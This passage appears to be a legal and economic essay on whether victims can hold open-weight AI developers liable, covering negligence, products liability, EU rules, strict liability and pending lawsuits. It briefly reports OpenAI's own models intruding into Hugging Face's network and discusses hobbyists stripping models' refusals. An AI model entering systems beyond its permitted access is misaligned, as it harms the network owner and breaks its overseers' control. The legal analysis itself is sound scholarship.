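Ana must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) starts from the general American rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. The rule comes from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow but do not have to. The duty protects strangers as well as customers, so Ana does not need to have used the model.

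Judges can make exceptions for policy reasons, and often have for ordinary sales. For example, they have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences. The developer would compare itself to a car dealer, because most people who download a model use it lawfully. Ana would cite a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory storing anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

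Neither comparison fits well, because a model has many lawful uses, unlike anthrax, and can teach its user to commit crimes, unlike a car. A court would probably be more willing to find a duty if the model had a rare and dangerous ability. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should arise only from specific applications, not from the general models underneath them. Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity for foreseeable misuse indefensible, but accepts that courts may need to narrow the duty so that developers can still release useful models.

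Ana must also prove a breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under the test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If filtering hacking material out of the training data would have cost $2 million and prevented $20 million in expected harm, the developer was negligent not to filter it.

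Keeping the weights private is also a precaution. Its cost is the developer's lost profit, π, plus the benefit that other people would have lost, B. The harm it prevents is H. Under the same test, the release itself is negligent when

π + B < H

This is also the condition under which release leaves society worse off. In case A, where π is 40, B is 30 and H is 100, release would be negligent, while in case B it would not. If courts applied the rule perfectly, they would therefore find negligence only in releases that leave society worse off. But juries do not have figures for B and H, and courts usually ask whether the defendant skipped a particular precaution, not whether it should have gone ahead at all.

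Ana's lawyers would look for such a precaution. They might argue that the developer, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, never tested what the model could do once someone had removed its refusals, or that it never gave defenders early access. As more developers adopt these practices, it gets easier to call a developer that skips them careless, but Axios notes that norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Nobel and colleagues describe a likely defence, which is that nobody can build safeguards into public weights that users cannot remove. This defence answers a complaint about weak safeguards, but it does not justify releasing a model whose safety depended on them.

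Publishing safety tests can also expose a developer to liability. If the company had reported that its model was good at hacking, Ana could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. Nobel and colleagues warn that developers may respond by disclosing less.

### Whether the release caused the injury

Suppose the police seize the attacker's computer and find the derivative model on it. Without that evidence or the logs that a hosted service can keep, Ana's claim would probably fail. Ramakrishnan points out that this need for proof gives a developer a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. The risk that a court will find that choice careless discourages developers from making it, but only if victims can get their cases that far.

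Ana must then show that the attack would not have happened without the release. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another open model. Close substitutes therefore weaken Ana's claim as well as reducing H. When several developers publish equally capable models, each can use this defence.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof when a whole class of victims could not meet them. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved women injured by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. California's Supreme Court let them sue the drug's manufacturers even though they could not identify which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. This method would be hard to apply to open models, because they differ in ability and have no sales figures from which to calculate market shares.

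Even if Ana proves that the release caused the attack, she must also connect her injury to what the developer did wrong. If its fault was a lack of testing, she must show that more testing would have changed the outcome. The developer could argue that it would have published the model anyway, or that the hobbyist would have removed any safeguard added after testing. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers this obstacle serious enough to justify strict liability.

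Ramakrishnan answers that judges often help plaintiffs at this point, especially when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This rule would help Ana if the developer had skipped its tests for hacking ability, but it would help her less in proving which model the criminal used.

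The developer's next defence is that a criminal, not the developer, attacked the hospital, but this does not necessarily defeat the claim. Under the *Restatement*, someone else's crime does not excuse a careless defendant when the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The hobbyist's changes are also easy to foresee, since people routinely remove refusals from open models. A judge might still decide that two deliberate acts by strangers make the injury too remote from the release.

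### When the original model is only a component

The developer could also compare its model to a defect-free part that someone else built into a dangerous product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a US Navy sailor who died of an asbestos-related cancer sued companies that made valves and pumps for his ship. Other companies had made the asbestos materials that injured him. California's Supreme Court rejected both the strict liability and negligence claims, and doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that people might use with its own.

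That concern applies strongly to a general-purpose model, which thousands of people may adapt for purposes its developer never considered. But the court did not rule out liability where the defendant's own product contributes substantially to the harm, so the defence depends on what the modifier added.

In Ana's case, the hobbyist removed the model's refusals, but the ability to break into the hospital came from the original weights. The developer looks less like the valve maker because its own product supplied the dangerous part. The comparison would be much stronger if the hobbyist had taken a model with little hacking ability and trained it on a large collection of attack code. Many derivatives fall between these cases, and expert witnesses would have to test both the original and modified models to estimate how much of the ability the modification added.

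Even if Ana wins, the developer may not pay for everything. Suppose the jury assigns it 10% of the fault and the rest to the criminal, the hobbyist and the hospital. In California, a negligent defendant may have to pay all of the victim's financial losses but only its own share of the damages for pain and disability. If nobody else can pay, the developer owes Ana $640,000 of her $1 million. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share of all damages, it owes $100,000.

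### Losses without physical injury

Ana's physical injury greatly helps her claim. Suppose the attack also closed a pharmacy inside the hospital for a month, and its owner lost $50,000 in sales but suffered no injury or damage to the shop. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial harm, partly because a single accident can cost an almost unlimited number of people money.

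The rule matters a great deal for open models because most fraud takes money without injuring anyone. Someone who loses $20,000 to a scam written with a derivative model can sue the fraudster but will struggle to sue the developer for negligence. The rule's exact scope is uncertain. Ramakrishnan suggests that it might complicate a claim over money stolen from a bank account, though not necessarily one over cryptocurrency stolen from the victim's own digital wallet. Nobel and colleagues cite an argument that data on a computer is property separate from the software, so someone whose files are destroyed in an attack might be able to claim for property damage.

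Courts also limit claims for emotional harm without physical injury. This limit affects people whose faces appear in faked sexual images, but some of them can use statutes on sexual exploitation, so they may not need to rely on negligence alone.

### Products liability when the product is free

Ana might prefer to bring a products liability claim, which concerns defective goods. Under one California test, if she shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence case, she would have to prove that the company was careless.

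Courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law. In 2023, a California court decided that social media platforms were not products, although it allowed negligence claims against them to continue. In 2025, a federal court in Florida held that Character Technologies' chatbot was a product, in a case that followed a user's suicide. A commentary in Lawfare argues that AI should count as a product because it can do harm on a massive scale.

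Even if a model is a product, giving it away may take it outside these rules, which apply to companies that sell or commercially distribute goods. Section 20(b) of the *Restatement* volume on products liability extends them to companies that provide products to promote their use or "some other commercial activity". A free shampoo sample clearly qualifies. As Ramakrishnan reads the section, a developer that releases weights to increase demand for its other products is arguably distributing them commercially, though this is not entirely clear, while a developer with no commercial motive almost certainly is not.

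The developers that stand to gain the most from release are therefore the most likely to face products liability. Moonshot has commercial agreements with hosting companies, so its release of K3 is hard to describe as a gift. Meta could have faced the same argument over Llama. A university that publishes a model for research would probably face only negligence claims.

Products liability may also fit Ana's complaint badly. If the model did what its developer intended and the mistake was to publish it, the fault lies in the decision to release it, not in its design. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law fits such cases better because it directly concerns the developer's conduct. The developer could also argue that the hobbyist substantially changed the product before it did any harm. This is a traditional defence, and its success often depends on whether the manufacturer could foresee the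 change.

### Licences, gifts and control

The developer's licence probably provides the model "as is" and disclaims liability, as nearly all open-source licences do. Such a clause can defeat a claim by someone who accepted it, such as a business that ran the model and lost its own data. But Ana never accepted the licence, and a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the developer and the hobbyist cannot sign away her right to sue. The developer could require downloaders to reimburse it for any damages, but a hobbyist with no money couldn't pay.

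Open-source developers have had considerable protection from liability in practice. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites a review of legal scholarship in which no article supported including them in a system of software liability. The usual reasons are that they give their work away, volunteers do much of it, and everyone benefits from it.

Choi disagrees and compares donated code to donated food. At common law, a person who gives away spoiled food gets no special protection for having given it away. Legislatures later gave food donors limited protection. The federal food donation law of 1996, for example, does not shield donors from liability for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Choi proposes a similar approach to code, in which donors would be liable in principle but could qualify for limited protection.

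Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, applies the argument to AI models. The common assumption that the label "open source" brings immunity resembles charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits and that courts have largely abandoned. In Choi's view, public benefit does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

The comparison makes a convincing case that a gift can create liability. It helps Ana less, because spoiled food injures the person who eats it without anyone else committing a crime. A court could agree with Choi that free release gives no immunity and still decide that the developer is not responsible for what a hobbyist and a criminal did afterwards.

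In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, free software for building websites, argues that people should answer for the choices they control. Developers control training, testing and release. Companies that build products control which data and tools a model can reach, and whether a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. The owner of a fraudulent site built on Drupal is responsible for it, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because the owner used its code.

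This makes sense when a company connects a model to a customer database and lets it delete records without approval, because the company could have prevented the loss far more easily than the original developer. In Ana's case, however, the criminal controlled the model's use, and after the release no honest company was in a position to control it and protect the hospital.

The Drupal founder accepts that release can be the last moment of meaningful control over a model that makes catastrophic harm much easier, but had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model did so. The essay also notes that many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later injures someone. But the bar can see that the customer is drunk, whereas a developer that publishes weights never meets the attacker. The principle of control therefore supports dividing responsibility,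 but developers remain responsible for a careless release.

### The European rules

If Ana lived in the European Union, she could rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so she would have to prove that the product was defective and injured her, but not that anyone was careless. Courts will probably judge models published before that date under the previous directive, from 1985, which does not mention software.

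The new directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Choi quotes the preamble's reason, that liability might hamper innovation or research. The exemption does not cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

A company that publishes weights to sell other services falls between these descriptions, and European courts will have to decide whether its release is commercial. The licence also matters, because software is free and open-source under the directive only if users can freely use, modify and redistribute it. Moonshot's K3 licence may not meet that condition because it has special terms for large hosts.

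Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. This rule could cover a company that sells a version of the model with its refusals removed. Ana's hobbyist gave the model away, so the rule probably would not apply.

The original developer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the model. It would argue that the hobbyist created the defect, and Ana would reply that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were easy to remove. The directive does not settle this disagreement. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a change can count as substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that carefully studied the removal of its safeguards might therefore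 find it harder to shift responsibility to the person who removed them.

If Ana gets past these difficulties, other parts of the directive help her. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her, and the manufacturer cannot exclude that liability by contract. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they did not use professionally. So the hospital could not recover the cost of restoring its systems, nor could a fraud victim recover lost savings.

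The EU has other rules that bear on developers, but none gives Ana an equivalent claim.

| EU measure | What it would mean for Ana | Free, open models | People who modify models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation without proof of carelessness | Exempt if supplied non-commercially | Liable as manufacturers after a substantial modification, if they supply the result commercially |
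| Proposed AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Easier proof in claims based on fault | No general exemption | Covered under national rules on fault |
| AI Act | No damages, but regulators can fine companies | Exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Subject to developers' duties only after a large modification |

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Victims who want to prove fault must now rely on each country's own law. The withdrawal did not affect the Product Liability Directive, which covers software, so Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* is wrong to describe it as leaving all AI systems outside European product liability.

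The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them against cyberattacks, even if they publish the weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) found the act unclear about when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, and reported that EU officials expected this to happen rarely. Commission guidance issued that July set an indicative threshold for modifications at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so Ana's hobbyist would fall well below the threshold. A developer's breach of the act could still help Ana, because a court may presume that a product is defective if it violates safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.

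### The suits against Stability AI and OpenAI

A case similar to Ana's is now before a federal court in California. In July 2026, lawyers added Stability AI to a class action that three Tennessee teenagers had brought against Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, over sexual images made from photographs of them. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the complaint alleges that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image tools. The claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

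Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms bringing the case, says other companies built "nudify" apps on Stability AI's models. It proposes a separate nationwide class for people whose childhood photographs were used in such apps. The suit also relies on federal laws that let victims of child sexual exploitation and trafficking sue, which may help the plaintiffs avoid the usual limits on claims for emotional harm.

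Unlike Ana, the plaintiffs make specific allegations about the developer's choices. They allege that Stability AI knew it had trained the first Stable Diffusion on data containing child sexual abuse images. The company introduced stronger safeguards in version 2 but weakened them after users complained, according to the complaint as reported in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. If the evidence supports this, the company knew of the risk and could have reduced it. Michigan Public cites a study in which university researchers found that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual and other explicit content than version 2, and that version 2 had been much less popular. The study does not establish why the company made the change. Stability AI says that safety is a priority and that it has robust safeguards.

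Causation may still be hard to prove. If the app used the first version of the model, the later weakening of safeguards did not contribute to these images, and the plaintiffs would have to rely on how Stability AI trained and released that first version. They must also address the role of the app's developer, who came between Stability AI and the perpetrator. There appears to be no reported ruling on the claims against Stability AI.

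An earlier copyright case suggests that courts will at least consider holding an open-weight developer responsible for what others do with its model. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, artists sued Stability AI and other companies that had created or used Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 the judge let the artists proceed with their claim that Stability AI had induced copyright infringement, partly because of comments by its chief executive, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). The decision has limited value for Ana because inducement depends on evidence that the company meant others to infringe, and the developer in her case never wanted anyone to attack a hospital.

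A defendant is easier to identify when the model never left its developer's control. On 29 September 2026, a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court over the intrusion at Hugging Face. The group accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking California's laws on computer access and fraud, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

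OpenAI had already announced that its own models were responsible, so the group does not need to find the model or its operator. The case involves no hobbyist who modified the model or criminal who directed it. A California law also prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. That law would not help Ana much, because the developer in her case would blame two people rather than the model.

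The suit may still fail. The plaintiff is an advocacy group, not Hugging Face, the company whose network OpenAI's models entered. The group claims that the incident forced it to divert work and resources. It seeks an injunction to change OpenAI's practices, not damages, so a victory could make OpenAI more careful but would not by itself compensate Hugging Face.

### How much of the weakness is settled law

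American law offers little help to victims who lose only money, including most victims of fraud, and EU product liability law excludes them. For people with physical injuries, the law is mostly untested. Under existing rules, American judges could find that a developer owed Ana a duty and remained responsible despite the hobbyist's changes and the criminal's attack, but they also have respectable grounds for dismissing her claim. In Europe, much depends on what counts as a commercial release and whether easily removed safeguards are a defect.

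A favourable ruling would raise χ, the share of the harm that the developer pays for, but it would help only victims who can trace their injury to the developer. In the earlier tracing example, χ was 0.125 if courts always made the developer pay in full for traced harm. If victims who trace their injury win only 40% of the time, χ falls to 0.05. If half of all the harm is also purely financial and victims can recover none of it, χ falls to 0.025. These success rates are guesses. Even if courts resolved every open question in favour of victims, χ could not exceed 0.125 in this example, because most of the harm would never reach court.

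A developer may take more care than one would expect from these figures. It has to pay lawyers even when it wins, and the first large judgment could come from a case like the one against Stability AI. These risks matter most to a company with American assets and a reputation to protect, and much less to one that the American courts Ramakrishnan discusses cannot easily reach.

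## Whether stricter liability would close the gap

Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, even to a victim who can trace an injury to its model. Strict liability would remove that defence, although the victim would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

### Making the developer weigh the release itself

The economic case for strict liability is that it makes even a careful company count the harm it causes others. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how often they do it, using driving as an example. Suppose reasonable care costs a driver $50 per trip, and each trip still causes others $70 in expected harm. Under negligence, a careful driver pays only the $50 and so would make a trip worth $90 to them, although it costs society $120. Under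 strict liability, the driver would count the full $120 and not make the trip.

If careful testing would satisfy a court, a developer deciding whether to publish weights compares its profit with the cost of testing and ignores the harm that testing does not prevent. Strict liability adds that remaining harm to the developer's costs.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot easily observe. A court may never learn how hard a developer's staff tried to remove the model's safeguards before release, or whether they dropped a line of testing that was going badly. Under negligence, a developer may skip such work without being held liable, whereas a strictly liable developer gains from every precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. In Shavell's analysis, the court needs to know only how much harm occurred. But Shavell sets aside questions of causation, which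 are often the hardest to answer for open-weight models.

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible must pay for injuries even if they were careful. The forum post *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* reports that the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, has recommended strict liability specifically for the malicious use of open-sourced weights.

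Under the *Restatement*, an abnormally dangerous activity must pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must also be uncommon. Ramakrishnan expects the second condition to become harder to meet as more developers publish models with dangerous abilities. Victims would then lose the protection of strict liability as the danger spread. Shavell calls the condition a mistake for much the same reason, since common activities cause harm more often. He found no other country that imposes it. Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell dangerous goods rather than use them. Victims of open-weight models would therefore probably need a new statute to hold developers strictly liable.

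Weil developed the argument in a July 2026 paper, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which holds that negligence law cannot take the place of strict liability. Courts in negligence cases look for a precaution that the defendant failed to take, and the paper argues that advanced models sometimes behave in ways that no known precaution prevents. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release a product negligent in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. The developers in the cases Ramakrishnan reviewed said they had taken reasonable precautions.

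This reply works better for a release than for driving, because publishing weights is a single decision that usually leaves a written record, while nobody can review every trip a driver makes. It works less well for a model that most people use lawfully, because such a model is not so harmful that nobody should use it.

### Paying for the harm without being paid for the benefit

The main objection to strict liability is that it makes the developer pay for the harm to others, H, but nobody pays the developer for the benefit to others, B. The table compares case A with a new case C, which differs only in having a larger B.

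| | Case A | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit, π | +40 | +40 |
| External benefit, B | +30 | +80 |
| Extra harm, H | 100 | 100 |
| Value to society, π + B − H | −30 | +20 |
| Value to the developer when χ = 0.05 | +35 | +35 |
| Value to the developer when χ = 1 | −60 | −60 |

Society gains 20 from release in case C, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm loses 60 and withholds the model. When χ is 0.05, the developer releases the model in both cases, which is right in case C and wrong in case A. No single value of χ gives the right decision in both, because the developer's own figures are identical in the two cases and it releases whenever χ is below 0.4.

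A perfectly informed court applying negligence could distinguish case A from case C, because release is negligent only when π + B is less than H. That sum is 70 in case A and 120 in case C, so the developer would owe damages only in case A. This advantage over strict liability depends on the court's estimate of B. If a jury put the benefit in case C at 50 instead of 80, it would find the release negligent, and a developer that expected this would withhold the model, as it would under strict liability.

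Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on other people. It also depends on whether people expose each other to similar risks, as drivers do. These factors favour different rules for open-weight release. A hospital poses far less risk to an AI developer than the developer's model poses to the hospital, which favours strict liability, but the large benefits to outsiders favour negligence.

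An English court took the opposite view of such benefits in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), reasoning that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, its use ought to be suppressed. This reasoning is sound when the owner's earnings are most of what the machine is worth to society. In case C they are only a third of it, 40 out of 120.

Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot foresee most of their uses. Suppose a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed as a result. A general rule of strict liability could make the original developer pay, even if it had no reason to doubt the university. Developers might then refuse to supply models for medical work. Vaccines offer a precedent, since liability probably drove some useful ones from the market, and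 research revived after Congress shielded the manufacturers.

A legislature could limit strict liability to the most dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would shield most ordinary uses from strict liability, but Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line clearly. A model that finds flaws in complex software helps both people repairing the software and people attacking it. Deciding whether that ability is abnormally dangerous requires weighing its risks against its benefits, as negligence does.

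### Whether subsidies could restore the balance

Shavell accepts that strict liability alone discourages activities with external benefits, and proposes a subsidy equal to the benefit. If a blasting company does $5,000 of harm on each job and gives the town $1,000 of benefit, it should pay $4,000. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, and a $1,000 subsidy reduces that to $4,000.

In case C, a subsidy of 80 would leave a strictly liable developer with 40 + 80 − 100 = +20, which equals society's gain. In case A, the correct subsidy is 30, and the developer would still lose 30 by releasing. The developer would therefore release in case C and not in case A, which is the right decision in both cases.

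The right subsidy is hard to set. Any amount above 60 makes release profitable in both cases, so an official who overestimated the benefit in case A could pay a developer to publish a harmful model. A jury deciding whether a release was negligent faces the same problem, but only for releases that lead to lawsuits, and only after people have used the model for a while. A subsidy office would have to value every release that might qualify. It could wait a few years before paying, but a start-up might not be able to wait that long.

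Ramakrishnan adds that a general subsidy would not correct decisions about what a model can do. Suppose one feature helps people find flaws in their own software. It adds 3 to the developer's profit and 10 to the benefit for others, but also 6 to the harm. Society gains 7 from the feature, but a strictly liable developer loses 3 and removes it. A fixed subsidy for the whole model does not change that decision, because the developer receives it either way. Officials would have to subsidise this feature and many others individually.

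Governments already encourage openness more crudely, by exempting open models from some rules. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses such exemptions as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. A regulator sets a threshold, θ, on a scale of openness from 0 to 1. If the model is less open than θ, the developer pays a penalty, p, which represents the cost of complying with the rules that open models are exempt from. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

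According to their formula, the developer keeps its model fully closed whenever p is smaller than

θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

Here α₀ (alpha) is the model's original performance and α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ (delta), its reputational reward for openness is ε (epsilon), and c measures the cost of running the model. Achieving more openness requires a larger penalty. A better original model also requires a larger penalty, because opening it costs more and its developer usually gives up more income.

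If the model is weak, a suitable penalty can leave both the developer and the specialist better off, because greater openness lets the specialist improve the model a great deal. If the model is strong, a penalty can only shift income from the developer to the specialist. When the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. When the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer may not offer the model at all.

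These results suggest that exemptions have the least influence on developers of the most capable models, whose hosted sales are worth the most. They do not establish that more openness is desirable, because Qiu and colleagues leave out the harm that users might do. An exemption is a poor substitute for Shavell's subsidy. With χ at 0.5, release costs the developer 10 in both case A and case C. An exemption worth 15 would lead it to release the model in both cases, although only one release is good for society.

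### When victims cannot trace the harm

Making developers strictly liable would not bring χ close to 1, because it would not help victims trace harm. Even at 0.125, the highest χ could reach in the earlier tracing example, the developer in case A would pay 12.5 and still gain 27.5 by releasing the model. Strict liability would raise its costs without changing its decision. It would also do little damage in case C, because the developer there would still release the model.

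*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* identifies this as an advantage of taxes over liability, because the threat of damages weakens when injurers might escape suit. A disadvantage of taxes is that officials must estimate the expected harm instead of waiting to see how much occurs.

Courts could in principle make up for untraced harm by awarding more in the cases they hear. If victims can trace one eighth of the harm, multiplying their damages by eight would restore the full charge of 100. But a few defendants would then face enormous bills that some could not pay. The multiplier would also have to vary with the type of harm, since investigators are much more likely to trace a disaster than a small fraud.

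Making developers pay more in damages could even make open release more attractive relative to hosted access. In the earlier comparison, the developer paid 12 for harm if it hosted the model and 5 if it published the weights. Suppose strict liability doubles victims' success rate in both cases. The developer would then pay 24 for hosting and 10 for publishing, so publishing would save it 14 instead of 7. Under negligence, a court may find the choice to publish careless, which offsets some of this incentive. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability has no such offset. A statute could provide one by applying strict liability only to open-weight releases, but developers of hosted models would then have less reason to prevent harm.

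#### The incentive not to test

Safety tests can give victims the evidence they lack, which can give developers a reason to skip them. Suppose a developer expects its model to do harm of 100, of which victims can trace 12.5%. A test costing 1 would reveal a flaw, and fixing the flaw would reduce the harm to 90. But the test report would also help victims prove what the model can do, which would raise the traced share to 25%. The developer would pay 12.5 in damages without the test, but 23.5 with it (22.5 in damages and 1 for the test). Skipping the test would therefore save the developer 11, even though running it would leave society 9 better off.

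Neither negligence nor strict liability removes this problem. Under negligence, a test report may show that the developer knew of a danger, but thorough testing is also its best evidence that it took care. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so this reason to test disappears. The developer still wants to prevent harm that victims could trace to it, but a report that helps them prove causation is now more likely to make it pay damages. Evidence that it knew of the danger can still lead a jury to award punitive damages as well. Ramakrishnan considers the effect particularly worrying for AI because so much of the expertise about its risks is inside the companies that would have to produce the evidence.

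Legislatures could give developers a stronger financial reason to investigate harm. Ramakrishnan suggests damages above the victim's loss when a developer failed to look for and report harm, or did not hire independent evaluators. Directors and officers could be personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe without having hired such evaluators. These measures would help most where victims can already bring a successful claim. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough and concludes that the law should also require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs.

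### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof to the extent that it could not pay the damages a court might award. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. Without extra safety work, the chance of that disaster is 2%. The developer can reduce it to 1% with a basic safety regime for $10 million, to 0.5% with an advanced one for $50 million, or to 0.1% with a comprehensive one for $200 million.

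A strictly liable developer can lose at most its $5 billion in assets, so a 1% chance of disaster costs it an expected $50 million, while the expected cost to society is $2 billion. The following totals are in millions of dollars and ignore the small effect of safety spending on the developer's assets.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected damages | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to society |
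|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | **60** | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | **400** |

The developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it least. The comprehensive regime is best for society, about $1.6 billion better than the basic one. Although courts hold this developer liable for all the harm, it can pay only one fortieth of it, so χ is 0.025.

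The release decision is distorted too. Under the basic regime, the developer gains by publishing the model if its extra profit exceeds $60 million, but society gains only if that profit plus the external benefit exceeds $2.01 billion. The threshold for society would fall to $400 million if the developer could be made to adopt the comprehensive regime.

Negligence may do better because a developer can avoid damages by taking enough care. Suppose courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, while one that adopts the basic regime still faces a total of $60 million. The developer therefore chooses the advanced regime, and the cost to society falls by $960 million. Even if courts might still find it liable, the advanced regime remains its cheapest option as long as it expects to lose fewer than 40% of cases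 after adopting it.

With these figures, negligence cannot also encourage the comprehensive regime, although Ramakrishnan suggests it would. A developer that does no safety work expects to lose only $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid damages. Courts would get more safety in this example by requiring less than the comprehensive regime, because a developer held to that standard would go back to the basic regime and accept the risk of losing everything.

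A richer company would behave better under either rule. If courts were perfect, negligence would lead a developer with more than $30 billion in assets to adopt the comprehensive regime, while strict liability would do so for one with more than $37.5 billion. Moonshot's valuation of about $35 billion in July 2026 lies between the two, though its shares might be worth very little after a disaster it was responsible for.

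Strict liability does even less good when victims are unlikely to trace the disaster to the developer. If the developer expects them to succeed less than a fifth of the time, even the basic regime costs more than it saves. Investigators would probably work much harder to trace a $200 billion disaster than an ordinary fraud, so tracing may be a smaller obstacle here than in most cases.

Liability can also encourage recklessness after a disaster. A developer facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky new product to try to earn enough to survive. Compulsory insurance could make more money available for victims, but only up to the amount insurers agreed to cover.

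### What legislators have proposed

California's SB 1047, the best-known attempt to write responsibility for derivative models into American law, required reasonable care rather than imposing strict liability. Hyperdimensional connects "reasonable care" with negligence law. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

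The original developer's duty extended to modified versions of its model unless the person who fine-tuned the model used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and spent more than $10 million. The hobbyist who removed the refusals in Ana's case would have met neither threshold, so a developer whose model was large enough to be covered would have had to plan for that kind of modification. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but this applied only to copies they controlled.

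SB 1047 would have made it harder for a developer to argue that it was not responsible for what others did with its weights. It would also have required developers to take reasonable care to make critical harms traceable to the model that caused them, which would have addressed the weakest point in most victims' claims. But the state's attorney general would have enforced these duties, so victims would not have gained a new right to damages. The bill also did not cover the many small harms that smaller models can do. Newsom objected that it applied only to the most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

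Later state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety protocols, including those against misuse in cyberattacks. These disclosures could help a victim show that a developer ignored its own rules, but they do not themselves provide compensation.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) opposed a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, arguing that it would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas had defended the proposal, arguing that conflicting state liability rules would slow innovation and burden smaller developers. Frazier's concern has some force for open weights, because a company that publishes weights cannot keep them out of a state whose rules it dislikes, whereas a company that hosts a model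 can refuse customers there.

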